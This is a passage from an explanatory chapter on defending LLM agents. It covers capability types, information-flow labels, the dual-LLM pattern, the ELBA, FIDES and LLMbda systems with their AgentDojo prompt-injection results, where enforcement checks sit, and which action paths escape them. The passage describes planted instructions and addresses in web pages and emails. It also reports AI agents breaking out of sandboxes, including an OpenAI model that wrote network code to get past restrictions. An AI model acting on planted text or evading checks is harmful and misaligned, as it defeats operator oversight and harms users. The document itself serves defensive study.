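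The module that defines an *abstract type* keeps the type's constructor private, so other code can get values of that type only through the module's functions. The airline could define a type `OwnerEmail` whose values come only from its customer database, and have `send_itinerary` accept only that type. The type checker would then reject an address copied from a web page, because it is ordinary text. These values are like the fields in the refund contract that the governing layer fills in, except that a program written by the model can store them and pass them around. The restriction would also stop the passenger from sending her itinerary to her real hotel, and every method in this section has the same problem.

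A *capability* is an unforgeable token that lets its holder use a particular resource. In the file system of Zhou and colleagues, a program receives a token of type `Path` for one folder, and can narrow it to a file in that folder by writing `root // "input.txt"`. It can't read `"/etc/passwd"`, because that is text and the reading function requires a `Path`. The type checker doesn't detect when the text after `//` leads out of the folder, but the operator resolves the real location when the program runs and rejects it. The airline could give its agent a token for one passenger's booking instead of a tool that accepts any booking reference.

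A program might keep such a token after the task that justified it has ended. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* with a compiler that tracks which capabilities each value holds. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes programs in Scala. If a program returns a function that still contains a file token, the token appears in the function's type, and the compiler rejects the program.

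The same tracking protects confidential data. TACIT wraps it in a type called `Classified`, and a program can work on the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities. Such a function could shorten a passport number to its last two digits, but it couldn't email the number, and its result stays classified. The model that writes the program never sees the contents. For summaries, the program can pass classified text to a second model that has no tools and no memory of earlier requests. TACIT relies on the second model's operator to maintain those limits, because the types can't show whether an outside service stores what it receives.

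An *information-flow label* is a mark on data that says where it came from or who may see it, and that the system carries along as the data is used. An integrity label says whether the data is trusted. A confidentiality label says whether it is secret or, more precisely, who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how labels combine:

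readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If the passenger, her travel agent and the airline's medical desk may read her itinerary, but only she and the medical desk may read her health declaration, then an email that draws on both may not go to the travel agent. For integrity, a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted.

Costa and colleagues use two main policies. A tool call with consequences may run only if the call and its arguments are trusted, and data may be sent only to people on that data's list of permitted readers. The first policy blocks the email to the false hotel because the address is untrusted, and the second blocks it because the hotel is not a permitted reader of the passport number. Under the second policy alone, the attacker could still choose any action that sent no data to an unauthorised reader.

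Labels are easy to track through ordinary code, where each line shows which values it uses. A language model reads its whole context at once, and nobody can reliably say which part led to a given word. Costa and colleagues therefore give everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read. After the model reads one untrusted web page, all its later calls are untrusted, and the first policy would stop the agent from taking any consequential action for the rest of the session.

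### One model with tools and one without

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to keep untrusted text out of the context that matters. His design has two language models and an ordinary program, the controller. The *privileged* model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and the design allows for it to go wrong at any moment. In Willison's example, a user asks for a summary of her latest email:

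1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model handles only variable names. If the email contains an order to delete all messages, the only model that reads the order cannot carry it out.

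The attacker can still influence what the variables contain. Willison describes a summary that tells the user to paste an encoded copy of her private data into a website in return for a funny picture of a monkey. In the airline's case, the quarantined model would extract the false address from the hotel's page, and the controller would insert it into `send_itinerary` without the privileged model seeing it. The pattern protects the choice of action better than the values the action uses. A label on the variable would fix this by letting the controller refuse an untrusted recipient.

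The pattern also rules out tasks in which the next step depends on what the untrusted text says. Suppose the passenger forwards a message from her tour operator and asks the agent to change her flights as needed. The right change depends on whether the operator has cancelled the tour, moved it or only changed the meeting point, which the privileged model cannot see. Willison permits one exception, in which the quarantined model chooses from a fixed list of categories and the controller checks that the answer is on the list before passing it on. The airline could use `cancelled`, `moved` and `no_change`, but no list covers everything a passenger might forward.

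Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and he pointed out that a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would defeat the protection.

### A type checker between the model and the world

Zhou and colleagues use a programming language to enforce the separation. With their Haskell library, ELBA, the model writes a short program instead of calling tools one at a time, and a type checker examines the whole program before any of it runs. A developer calls a function named `agent` with a prompt and a list of the functions the program may use, and the surrounding code determines the type the program must have. ELBA requests a program from the model and checks it against that type. It runs the program if the check succeeds, and otherwise returns the compiler's error message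 to the model for another attempt.

Their main example is an agent that searches for scientific papers and saves the references. Language models sometimes invent references, so every saved record has to come from DBLP, a public database of computer-science publications. The developer gives the agent three functions, shown here in simplified form:

```
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
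appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

The part after `::` is each function's type, with the input to the left of the arrow and the result to the right. The first function takes search words and returns a list of DOIs, the standard identifiers of papers. The second fetches the record for one DOI, and the third adds a record to the file. `BibIO` is an effect type that permits only these three operations. `Trusted Bib` is an abstract type, so a program can read a trusted record but can't build or alter one.

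Suppose the user wants the earliest paper on differential privacy. The model could write this program, along with an ordinary function `earliest` that compares the years:

```
do hits    <- dblpSearch "differential privacy"
   records <- mapM dblpFetchBib hits
   appendToBibFile (earliest records)
```

The program searches, fetches every record it finds and saves the one with the earliest year. It has the type `BibIO ()`, so ELBA runs it. If the model made up a reference and passed it to `appendToBibFile`, the checker would reject the program because the function requires a `Trusted Bib`, not text. If the model tried to write the made-up reference with Haskell's general `writeFile`, the program would have the type `IO` and also fail the check.

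A developer could get the same guarantee from a single tool that fetches a record and saves it in one step. But the model could not then sort or filter records in code, so it would have to read them one by one to find the earliest. An unrestricted Python interpreter would let the model sort the records, but would also let it invent a reference.

Zhou and colleagues tested the bibliography agent on 100 computer-science topics, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. None of its 925 references had a wrong author, year or DOI, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an agent that searched the web and wrote the references itself. The types guarantee the absence of these errors, provided DBLP is correct, but not that a paper is relevant to the topic. More surprisingly, the web-search agent used about four times as many model calls and 65 times as many input tokens, probably because it had to read everything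 that ELBA's programs handled in code.

The plan in the program above has to be fixed before any search results come back. When the agent needs the results to decide what to do next, the program can call `agent` again and include them in the new prompt. Since the new call sits inside a `BibIO` program, the second program must also have a `BibIO` type. A program can impose stricter limits on the agents it calls, for example by requiring a plain `Int`, but it can't give them looser limits than its own.

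Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that contain calls to a model. The proof treats the model as an arbitrary source of code, so the result holds however badly the model behaves. The proof assumes that the type system is sound. Standard Haskell has a few functions that get around effect types, so ELBA has to confine the model to Safe Haskell, a subset of the language that leaves them out.

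ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library, for information-flow labels. Each computation has a current label, which changes with everything the computation reads. If a program downloads a page from `phony.com` and then tries to write to a place that requires the user's level of trust, LIO stops it with an error. LIO makes this check at run time, after the type checker has accepted the program, so earlier steps may already have taken effect.

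LIO also lets a program have a sub-agent read untrusted data in a sealed compartment. The sub-agent's label changes, but the outer program keeps its own label and receives the result as a sealed value. It can pass this value unopened to a tool such as `sendDM`, which checks the message's label against the recipient. This is Willison's pattern, except that the sub-agent may still use any tool that its new label permits.

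### Tests on AgentDojo

Zhou and colleagues tested this version of ELBA on AgentDojo, the benchmark whose recorded attacks were also used for some of the results on temporal rules. *AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. The tasks take place in four simulated settings: an office with email and a calendar, a bank, a travel agency and the messaging service Slack. Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of pairs at over 900 and reports that the attacker's text appears where untrusted data naturally would, such as in the body of an email. Code then checks the final state to see whether, for example, money has moved.

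The Slack part has 21 user tasks and 5 attacks, which makes 105 pairs. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT 5.4 all resisted the attack in every pair, even with ELBA's policies switched off, so the standard test no longer shows whether a defence works on current models. *AgentDojo* describes its attacks as relatively simple. Zhou and colleagues also cite GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, which consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

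ELBA therefore simulated an attack that always takes over the sub-agent. Whenever a sub-agent received data containing the attacker's text, ELBA deleted the sub-agent's real task and left the data as its only prompt. The attack didn't have to trick the sub-agent, which had no other instructions to follow. ELBA ran the 105 pairs seven times, for 735 runs per model and setting.

| Model | Injections resisted without policies | Injections resisted with policies | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
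|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The 100% scores in the third column depend on a manual correction. AgentDojo counted 29 of the 2,940 runs with policies as successful attacks because the agent had opened a fixed web address. Zhou and colleagues read all 29 and found no harm, since the address carried no private data and their policies deliberately allow such visits. This seems reasonable, but counting these visits as successful attacks would lower the rate to 99%.

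With the policies on, the agents completed far fewer tasks, falling from between 67% and 76% of runs to between 40% and 48%. The attack accounts for little of this drop, because even without an attack the agents completed only 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with the policies on, compared with 14 to 18 with them off. Under the standard attacks, ELBA with policies completed 40 to 52 of 105 tasks, against 22 to 30 for CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Willison credits with fixing a flaw in his dual-LLM pattern. ELBA took about three times as long, mainly because its agents query the model again as data arrives. Type errors caused little of the delay, because programs needed an average of 0.13 retries per run, and the model failed to produce a valid program in 0.26% of runs.

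### Why a sound filter blocks legitimate work

A filter is *sound* if it never lets through an action that violates its policy. ELBA's policy on Slack is that an agent which reads untrusted data drops to the privileges of the data's source. This policy depends on where data came from, but honest and dishonest text can come from the same place. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks her agent to find a friend's payment details on his website and send him $50. The agent has to use an account number from a web page in a payment, which is also what an attacker would want it to do. Any rule based on the data's origin that blocks the attack would also block the payment the user asked for.

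The same conflict arises when the airline's passenger wants her itinerary sent to an address on a hotel's website. Better programming can't remove it, because the labels don't show whether the page is trustworthy, so someone has to supply that information. The airline could keep a list of verified hotel addresses, or show the passenger the address and the full text and wait for her to click to confirm.

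A filter that blocks half of all tasks can still be worth having if blocked actions go to a person for approval instead of failing. Zhou and colleagues cite *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) for the argument that such a filter can safely reduce the number of approvals. Under the policy, a person needs to review only the actions the filter blocks. Willison worried that users who have to confirm everything learn to click "OK" without reading, and fewer requests should make that less likely.

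### Labels inside the planner

Some legitimate work is blocked only because the agent read more than it needed. FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, tries to let that work proceed. It keeps the usual loop, in which a model requests one tool at a time, and adds labels to the planner, their name for the program that runs the loop.

When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation so far. It stores any field that would lower the conversation's trust level in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The other fields go into the conversation. Willison's pattern would hide an entire email, whereas FIDES can show the model the time the mail server received it and hide the subject and body. Before each tool call, the planner replaces the variable names with the stored values and checks the values' labels against the policies.

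FIDES can also ask a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer. Suppose a user wants a calendar entry if any of her emails proposes a meeting. The planner first asks whether any email does, allows only yes or no as an answer, and shows that answer to the main model. If the answer is yes, the planner asks for the details, keeps them in a variable and passes them to the calendar without showing them to the main model. The label on an answer records its type as well as its origin, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no and still refuse untrusted text. An attacker can then influence the plan by only one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction but can be enough to do damage. If the question is whether the tour operator has cancelled, whoever controls the answer can decide whether the passenger loses her flight.

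Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all four parts of AgentDojo, mostly with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was much easier to attack than those in the ELBA test. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, no attack succeeded against either agent, after Costa and colleagues discarded the cases they considered wrongly scored. The next table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks.

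| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies | FIDES, policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data helped in three of the four settings. In travel, the policies blocked almost nothing, so FIDES only made the work harder for a model that often confused its variables. FIDES's rate in travel rose from 41% to 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Many of the remaining failures in banking were intended, because the tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

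The labels in this test favoured the defence, because Costa and colleagues knew where the attacks would come from and marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An airline would have to guess which fields attackers might use, and a field it wrongly marked as trusted would go straight into the conversation. The tested version also left out restricted answers, so the results don't show how well they work.

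### What noninterference guarantees

Policies on labels stop the flows that the labels record. A stronger property, *noninterference*, requires that if two runs of the same agent differ only in untrusted data, such as the text of a web page, everything the agent labels as trusted is the same in both. For secrecy, it requires that if the runs differ only in secret data, everything public is the same, so nobody can learn anything about the secret from the public results.

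For secrets, FIDES guarantees only *explicit secrecy*, which covers data that the agent copies or transforms, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's decisions. If the agent contacts an outside wheelchair service only for passengers with a health declaration, the service learns who has one even from an empty message. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because full noninterference would in effect forbid the agent from calling any publicly visible tool after any tool that could read a secret.

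Leaks through decisions can be hard to see. Garby and colleagues discuss one that researchers have known since the 1970s, and this version adapts it to the airline:

```
absent = true
answer = true
if passenger.has_health_declaration: absent = false
if absent: answer = false
if answer: send_email(stranger, "yes")
```

If the passenger has a declaration, the third line changes `absent` and labels it secret. The program then skips the fourth line, so `answer` stays true and public, and the email goes out. If she has no declaration, the third line does nothing, the fourth sets `answer` to false, and no email goes out. The stranger therefore learns whether she has a declaration, although the last line uses only a public variable. A system that labels values only when the program changes them misses this leak, because `answer` doesn't change when she has a declaration and so is never labeled secret.

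Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which such leaks can't occur. Its programs can send a prompt to a model, copy or clear a conversation, and run code that the model returns. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. If a program tries to add a message to a public conversation because of a decision that depends on a secret, the interpreter stops it. Otherwise, in a run where the secret was different and the program added no message, the missing message would reveal the secret.

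Because a language model samples its answers, the guarantee compares probabilities:

x ∼ y ⇒ ⟦x⟧ ⌣ ⟦y⟧

x and y are two starting points that look the same to an observer who can't see the hidden data. ⟦x⟧ gives the probability of each result the observer might see at the end, and ⌣ means that the two sets of probabilities are compatible. They are compatible if there is a third set of probabilities, with a total of at most 1, that is at least as high as both for every result. If the agent always finishes, this means the two sets must be equal.

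Suppose the agent writes "approved" 60% of the time for a passenger with a health declaration and otherwise never finishes. If it writes "approved" 80% of the time for a passenger without one, the two cases are compatible, because a single set of probabilities with "approved" at 80% covers both. If it instead writes "denied" 80% of the time for the passenger without a declaration, it violates the guarantee, because covering both cases would require 60% for "approved" and 80% for "denied", a total of 140%. The definition therefore allows a difference in how often the agent finishes, and an observer can learn a little from that difference.

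Garby and colleagues prove that every program in the calculus meets this condition, including programs that run code written by a model. The proof uses a modified version of the language that replaces each step whose label the observer can't see with an empty value. The results of this version can't depend on the hidden data, and it finishes at least as often as the original, so its probabilities are upper bounds for both runs. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for programs and formal proofs, and also wrote the interpreter in Lean, so the theorem applies to the program that actually calls the model. FIDES has a proof only for one particular loop, and ELBA's proof covers any property of the type system but isn't machine-checked.

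Real tasks still need exceptions, so the calculus has an instruction, `endorse`, that marks untrusted data as trusted. A program might endorse a category that a quarantined model chose from a list of eight, which gives an attacker at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of influence. FIDES makes a similar exception for restricted answers, but Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a given run whether a value passed as an intended exception or as a leak. In the calculus, an auditor can search the program text for `endorse`. A second theorem shows that endorsing data never weakens the protection of secrets.

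Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in the calculus on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. The agent writes its whole plan as code before it reads any untrusted data, and tests and revises the code on an artificial bank account until it works. It resisted the attack in 1,294 of 1,296 runs. Without attacks, it completed 31 to 36 of 48 task runs, depending on the model. When they removed `endorse` for two of the models, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 and from 31 to 26.

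The first figure is weaker evidence for the labels than it seems, because only 47 of the 144 pairs of task and attack tested them. In the other 97, the attacker needed an action that the finished plan didn't contain, so the attack would have failed without any labels. Both successful attacks came from one of the 47 pairs, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill as a file instructs and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. They succeeded because the model had endorsed the file. Removing `endorse` blocks the attack but also blocks the legitimate payment.

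The theorem also depends on things that Lean can't check. The developer has to label every source correctly. A likely mistake is to label the special-requests field in a booking as trusted because it sits in the airline's own database, and a passenger's planted instruction would then satisfy every check. The developer also has to put a check in front of every tool that matters, and all data has to pass through the calculus. The guarantee doesn't cover an action that reaches the payment system by another route. It also doesn't cover an ordinary program that restarts the agent whenever a check stops it. Each restart can reveal one more bit, so an attacker could read out a whole secret with enough restarts.

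## Where checks are placed and which actions never reach them

A contract restricts only actions that pass through the code checking it. If the airline's agent could get the bank to pay without calling `issue_refund`, the refund cap wouldn't apply, and the contract's records wouldn't show a violation.

An agent that can only look up bookings, change them and request refunds may have no way to act except through tool calls. But the airline's programmers might also use a coding agent to maintain the booking website. That agent can edit files, run commands and start programs, and a program it wrote earlier may do things that appear in no tool call. *Kairos* (2026), a paper on a monitor for agents, points out that a check on tool calls applies only to the actions an agent declares.

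Complete mediation requires every action to pass an enforcement point, but most actions don't need to be blocked. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses "mediation" for being present when an action happens and "enforcement" for blocking or changing it. A system that mediates only the actions it is likely to block lacks the history that later decisions need, such as a passenger's "yes" to a booking change.

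### Four places for a check

A *gateway* is a separate program between the agent and its tool servers, the programs that offer tools over a network. It receives the whole request, including the tool's name and the amount of a refund, so it can apply a detailed contract. It can check only the traffic that the airline routes through it.

The agent program's *dispatcher* receives each tool call from the model and starts the matching function. A check here also has access to the state of the conversation. Agentao makes its decisions at this point, and so do coding agents that ask the user for permission before running a command.

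A *policy engine inside the process* runs at the same moment as the dispatcher's own check, but applies rules written in a separate policy language or tracks labels on data. FIDES is an example. Such an engine can check a call's arguments against precise rules, but like the dispatcher's own check, it misses actions that don't go through the dispatcher.

The *kernel* is the core of the operating system, and programs need it to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A check in the kernel can therefore cover programs that the agent started indirectly. The check has access to file names, network addresses and the history of each process, but not to the contents of a message or the agent's reason for sending it. For example, it would detect a connection to the payment service but couldn't distinguish a $320 refund from a $3,200 one.

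### The 15 paths in guardscope

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) examines how much each placement covers. It lists 15 paths by which a model's decision can turn into an effect, and eight designs, each combining a placement with the routing and blocking around it. An action counts as checked if it crosses an enforcement point and as bypassed if it takes effect without crossing one. It counts as prevented if something outside the policy blocks it, such as a network traffic filter.

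Toyoda and colleagues first derived the outcomes by reasoning about each design. The table shows which paths three of the designs check.

| Path | Plain gateway | Agent program's permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that only computes in memory | No | Yes | No |
| File or network operation by the agent program itself | No | No | Yes |
| Program that the agent starts and waits for | No | Yes | Yes |
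| Program that keeps running after the call | No | No | Yes |
| Direct network connection | No | No | Yes |
| Request through a helper program on the same machine | No | No | Yes |
| Call to a tool server over HTTP, the web's protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a tool server running as a child process | No | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a tool server over another local connection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | No | Yes |
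| Work delegated to another agent | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Work submitted to a scheduler or similar service | No | No | Depends |
| Effect produced from the model's text without a tool call | No | No | Yes |
| Request to a tool server other than a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the agent | No | No | Yes |

The plain gateway always checks one path, the agent program's own permission system checks five, and the kernel checks 13. "Depends" means the outcome varies with the setup. For example, the permission system covers delegated work if the second agent uses the same dispatcher as the first.

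Two further designs strengthen the gateway. One adds a network filter that blocks direct connections. The other also routes local tool servers through the gateway, which raises the number of checked paths to three. A policy engine inside the process checks the same five paths as the permission system. According to Toyoda and colleagues, combining the permission system with a gateway also checks those five. The eighth design has no control.

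Five paths bypass the checks in every design below the kernel: operations by the agent program itself, programs that outlive the call, requests through local helpers, work submitted to a scheduler, and requests from a tool server back to the agent. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining checks below the kernel provides more information about each action without covering more actions. Their table suggests a small exception. A gateway alone can cover a tool's call to another tool server if that call goes through the gateway, and it's unclear why adding the permission system should remove that possibility.

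The list may also be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues compiled it by studying how real agent programs behave and discussing the question with two AI models, but they didn't prove that the fifteen paths are the only ones. They also classified existing products by where they place their checks, relying mostly on documentation. Gateways formed the largest group, and ActPlane was the only system they found that enforces an agent's policy in the kernel.

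### What the test runs found

The software tests a control by running 15 fixed actions through a real agent program and comparing the control's records with those of a separate sensor in the kernel. No language model takes part, so every run contains the same actions. Before each run, the software sends one action that the policy must refuse and waits for the refusal, because a control that hadn't finished starting would look like one that misses actions. A refusal during the run counts only if the sensor finds no trace of the refused action.

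Seven of the 15 actions were calls to tool servers. The other eight opened direct network connections, started programs, wrote files or accessed credentials. Toyoda and colleagues combined the permission system of an agent program called Pi with a gateway from Microsoft's agent governance toolkit. Together these checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any policy check. Credential access is the most worrying of these for the airline, because a stolen key could still be useful long after the agent has stopped.

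The strongest gateway design also checked all seven tool calls, and its network filter blocked two direct connections, which left six actions unchecked instead of eight. In this workload, blocking direct connections therefore reduced unchecked actions more than adding a second check to calls that already had one.

The kernel control, ActPlane, checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and denying one. It missed all seven tool calls and one of the network actions because none of its *hooks*, the points where a program attaches to the kernel, covered them. ActPlane and the combination of permissions and gateway had only one missed action in common, so all three together would have checked 14 of the 15. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining layers like this, but they didn't run that combination.

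Most of the measured results follow closely from the definitions, since a gateway can't record a file write that never reaches it. The ActPlane run is more informative because its coverage fell well short of what the kernel position allows. A product's location therefore gives only an upper limit on its coverage, so a buyer would also need to know which hooks the product uses.

The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 are based only on reasoning. The actions also weren't a sample of real agent behaviour, so eight out of 15 doesn't estimate how often actions escape checks in practice. "Checked" means only that the action reached an enforcement point. A gateway that approved every refund would get the same score as one that compared each refund with the fare.

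### What the kernel can't interpret

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a project in which an agent must run the tests before it commits new code to the project's history. If the agent writes a script that includes the commit and runs it later, a check on tool calls detects only a request to run a script. ActPlane labels the agent's process and passes the label to every program that process starts, so it can still trace the commit to the agent. It also records whether the tests have succeeded since the last change to the code.

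Zheng and colleagues tested this with 38 rules from real projects and 190 recorded runs, of which 114 broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, and three systems that check tool calls, including FIDES, detected between 34% and 40%. When an apparently harmless file contained the forbidden action, those three detected almost no violations. The comparison favours ActPlane because they designed the benchmark to include indirect actions, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary work. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 runs that followed the rules, usually because a language model had translated a rule too broadly.

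The kernel's ordinary refusals don't identify which rule an action broke. When ActPlane returned only a generic refusal, the agent complied after 31.4% of detected violations. With an explanation, such as a reminder to run the tests first, the rate was 97.7%. Structured refusals had a similar benefit in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

Even with better explanations, the kernel has no access to the meaning of an action. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 software projects and found that ActPlane could enforce 607 of them, or 45%. Most of the others required checking a file's contents, and some concerned only the agent's reasoning or style. The airline could use the kernel to ensure that only one program connects to the bank, but it would need another check to compare a refund with the fare.

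The timing of a kernel check also matters, because killing a process after an operation can stop further damage but can't reverse a payment that has already been sent. ActPlane can refuse an operation before it happens or kill the process afterwards, but Toyoda and colleagues ran it in a mode that, according to Zheng and colleagues, supports only killing the process. ActPlane adds little delay, with a measured overhead of 1.9% on agent tasks and at most 8.4% on a much heavier workload. However, it failed to load on two of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues mention.

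### Approvals that stop only one action

A dispatcher can check an action correctly and still let a related one through. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, five of which can pause for human approval before an action. In all five, if the model requested two actions in the same step, the pause held only the one that needed approval and the other went ahead. If the airline's agent requested a refund and an email confirming it, the email could go out before a staff member had approved or refused the refund.

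Khan argues that these frameworks' documentation leads operators to expect a pause to stop everything with a side effect, which is more than the software does. He doesn't claim that all the frameworks have a bug. When he connected real models to unmodified frameworks, an action escaped the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened every time the model planned two actions with side effects in parallel. On ordinary customer-service tasks from τ-bench, models made changes one at a time and the problem didn't appear, although planted text could cause it. Concordat avoids this failure by turning off parallel tool calls.

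Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that must admit every side effect. It holds all side effects during a pause, so pausing no longer depends on the framework correctly stopping its own parallel work. It adds about one millisecond to each change. SoundGate's guarantee depends on every side effect passing through it (complete mediation), which Khan enforces with the kernel for network traffic but not for shared files or local communication between programs. *Kairos* also works outside the agent, and can apply a file change to a copy that only the agent sees until someone approves or rejects it.

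### A control plane for coding agents

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, moves many of the checks to before the agent starts. His software, Rel(AI)Build, keeps a central collection of agent definitions, each of which contains a prompt, a list of tools and a permission level. When a programmer installs a definition, the software compares the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with the recorded value and aborts if they differ. It also rejects a definition whose tools exceed its permission level, such as one for a read-only agent that includes command-line access.

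This check covers what a definition declares, not what the agent later does, so Rel(AI)Build also checks some actions at run time. In the coding programs Claude Code and Cursor, it installs hooks that compare each shell command with patterns from known attacks before the command runs. It also divides a project into phases, such as design, implementation and testing, and code prevents a phase from starting before the previous one has ended. If a phase included delegated file changes, it can't end until a security scan finds nothing wrong.

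Whether declared permissions are enforced depends on the program that runs the agent. Rel(AI)Build can translate one definition for seven coding programs, but Madatha reports that four of them (Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro) enforce few or none of the declared permissions at run time. If an airline programmer switched from Claude Code to one of those four, the agent would still be defined as "read-only", but there might be nothing to stop it from writing.

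Rel(AI)Build also links each changed file to a requirement in the specification, but it relies on the agent to report the link. Comparing the agent's report with the files that actually changed can reveal an unreported edit, but only after the agent has made it. Madatha acknowledges this limit and doesn't claim to have solved prompt injection.

He tested the install check, the permission levels and the attack patterns with 45 deliberate violations, and the software caught all of them. He explains that this shows only that hand-written detectors recognise the inputs he made for them, and he reports no comparison of results with and without the software. In a separate survey of public code repositories, he found that 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files declared any permissions. His search method was fragile, but if the figure is roughly right, an install-time check would have very little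 to examine in most projects.

Toyoda and colleagues illustrate one of the five paths in guardscope with Claude Code's file-editing tools, whose operations they say the agent program's permissions miss. According to Madatha, however, Claude Code can run a hook before every write. The hook examines the request rather than the operation in the kernel, but that may be enough to enforce a rule about which files the agent can change. Fewer paths may therefore escape below the kernel for some agent programs than for Pi.

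### OpenShell

NVIDIA's *OpenShell* uses the kernel to force the agent's traffic through a check that can read it. The agent runs in a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network, and the restrictions also apply to programs the agent starts. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks every outgoing request. For some types of traffic, including HTTP and MCP, operators can configure the supervisor to allow reading from a service but not writing to it.

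The supervisor also keeps the real credentials and adds them to a request only after the network and authorisation checks have passed. A separate tool, the policy prover, checks whether a proposed policy stays within the operator's limits. If it doesn't, the prover gives an example of an action that would exceed them.

According to NVIDIA's documentation, file and process restrictions are fixed when an OpenShell sandbox starts, while network rules and the choice of model service can change during a run. An operator can therefore grant access to a new service without restarting the agent, but anyone who can edit the network rules can also open a new network route. Open Source For You describes OpenShell as a framework built on existing Linux security mechanisms, so its isolation depends on those mechanisms and on how well OpenShell configures them.

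NVIDIA, which makes OpenShell, claims that "every action passes through policy enforcement" and that model output can't influence the enforcement. Toyoda and colleagues didn't test OpenShell. The first claim also covers very different kinds of check. OpenShell may examine a request to a configured web service in detail, but its file restrictions only determine whether the agent may use a given location. An agent allowed to edit a website's code can therefore introduce a pricing error without violating those restrictions.

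### Finding the remaining routes

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems from which they were meant to be isolated (TechRadar, *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*). Some of the agents had exploited vulnerabilities, while others had used internet access that a configuration error had left open. In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reported another attempt, by an internal OpenAI model, to get past a sandbox's network limits. Operators therefore can't assume that a route is closed because it is described that way in a diagram or prompt.

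*ZeroGate* (2026), a paper on faster checks for agents, lists what complete mediation has to cover: repeated attempts, other credentials, direct calls to a service, programs started from the command line and background processes. Many operators first have a new control record its decisions without blocking anything. This can reveal gaps, but it doesn't show that the control can stop an action. *ZeroGate* recommends that before relying on a control, the operator try to reach the protected service directly with the agent's own credentials, then switch the control off and confirm that the action becomes impossible. According to the paper, its research version doesn't achieve complete mediation against a hostile holder of an access token.

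Counting the paths an agent can take to the system can correct a developer's own claims about coverage. *Governed MCP* (2026), which presents a system that checks tool calls in the kernel, first reported 123 paths, all of them mediated. The paper withdrew that claim after a rebuilt test found 59 paths, of which 43 were mediated. The change in the total also shows how much a coverage percentage depends on what is counted as a path, so two products with "90% coverage" may protect quite different things.

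The airline's refund check depends less on a complete list of routes to the bank, because the governing layer keeps the bank key. If the bank accepts only requests made with that key, a script or background program that reaches the bank another way still can't pay anyone. The coding agent's file changes have no comparable safeguard outside its machine, so the airline still needs the sandbox and the kernel for those.

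## Actions that satisfy the contract and still do harm

Last month, a passenger cancelled a refundable ticket that had cost her $320. An airport employee gave her a $350 voucher in place of the money, and she has since spent it. She now asks the airline's LLM agent for a refund. The booking reference is valid, the amount is within the cap, the booking is in her name, and she clicks to confirm. Every check works as its programmers intended and the request passes them all, so the governing layer pays her $320 she was no longer owed.

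The payment went wrong because nobody had written a condition about vouchers, which the airline keeps in a separate system. Other harmful actions satisfy the contract because code can't check the condition that matters, because several permitted actions cause harm in combination, or because someone gets the agent to use another person's authority.

### Constraints that nobody wrote

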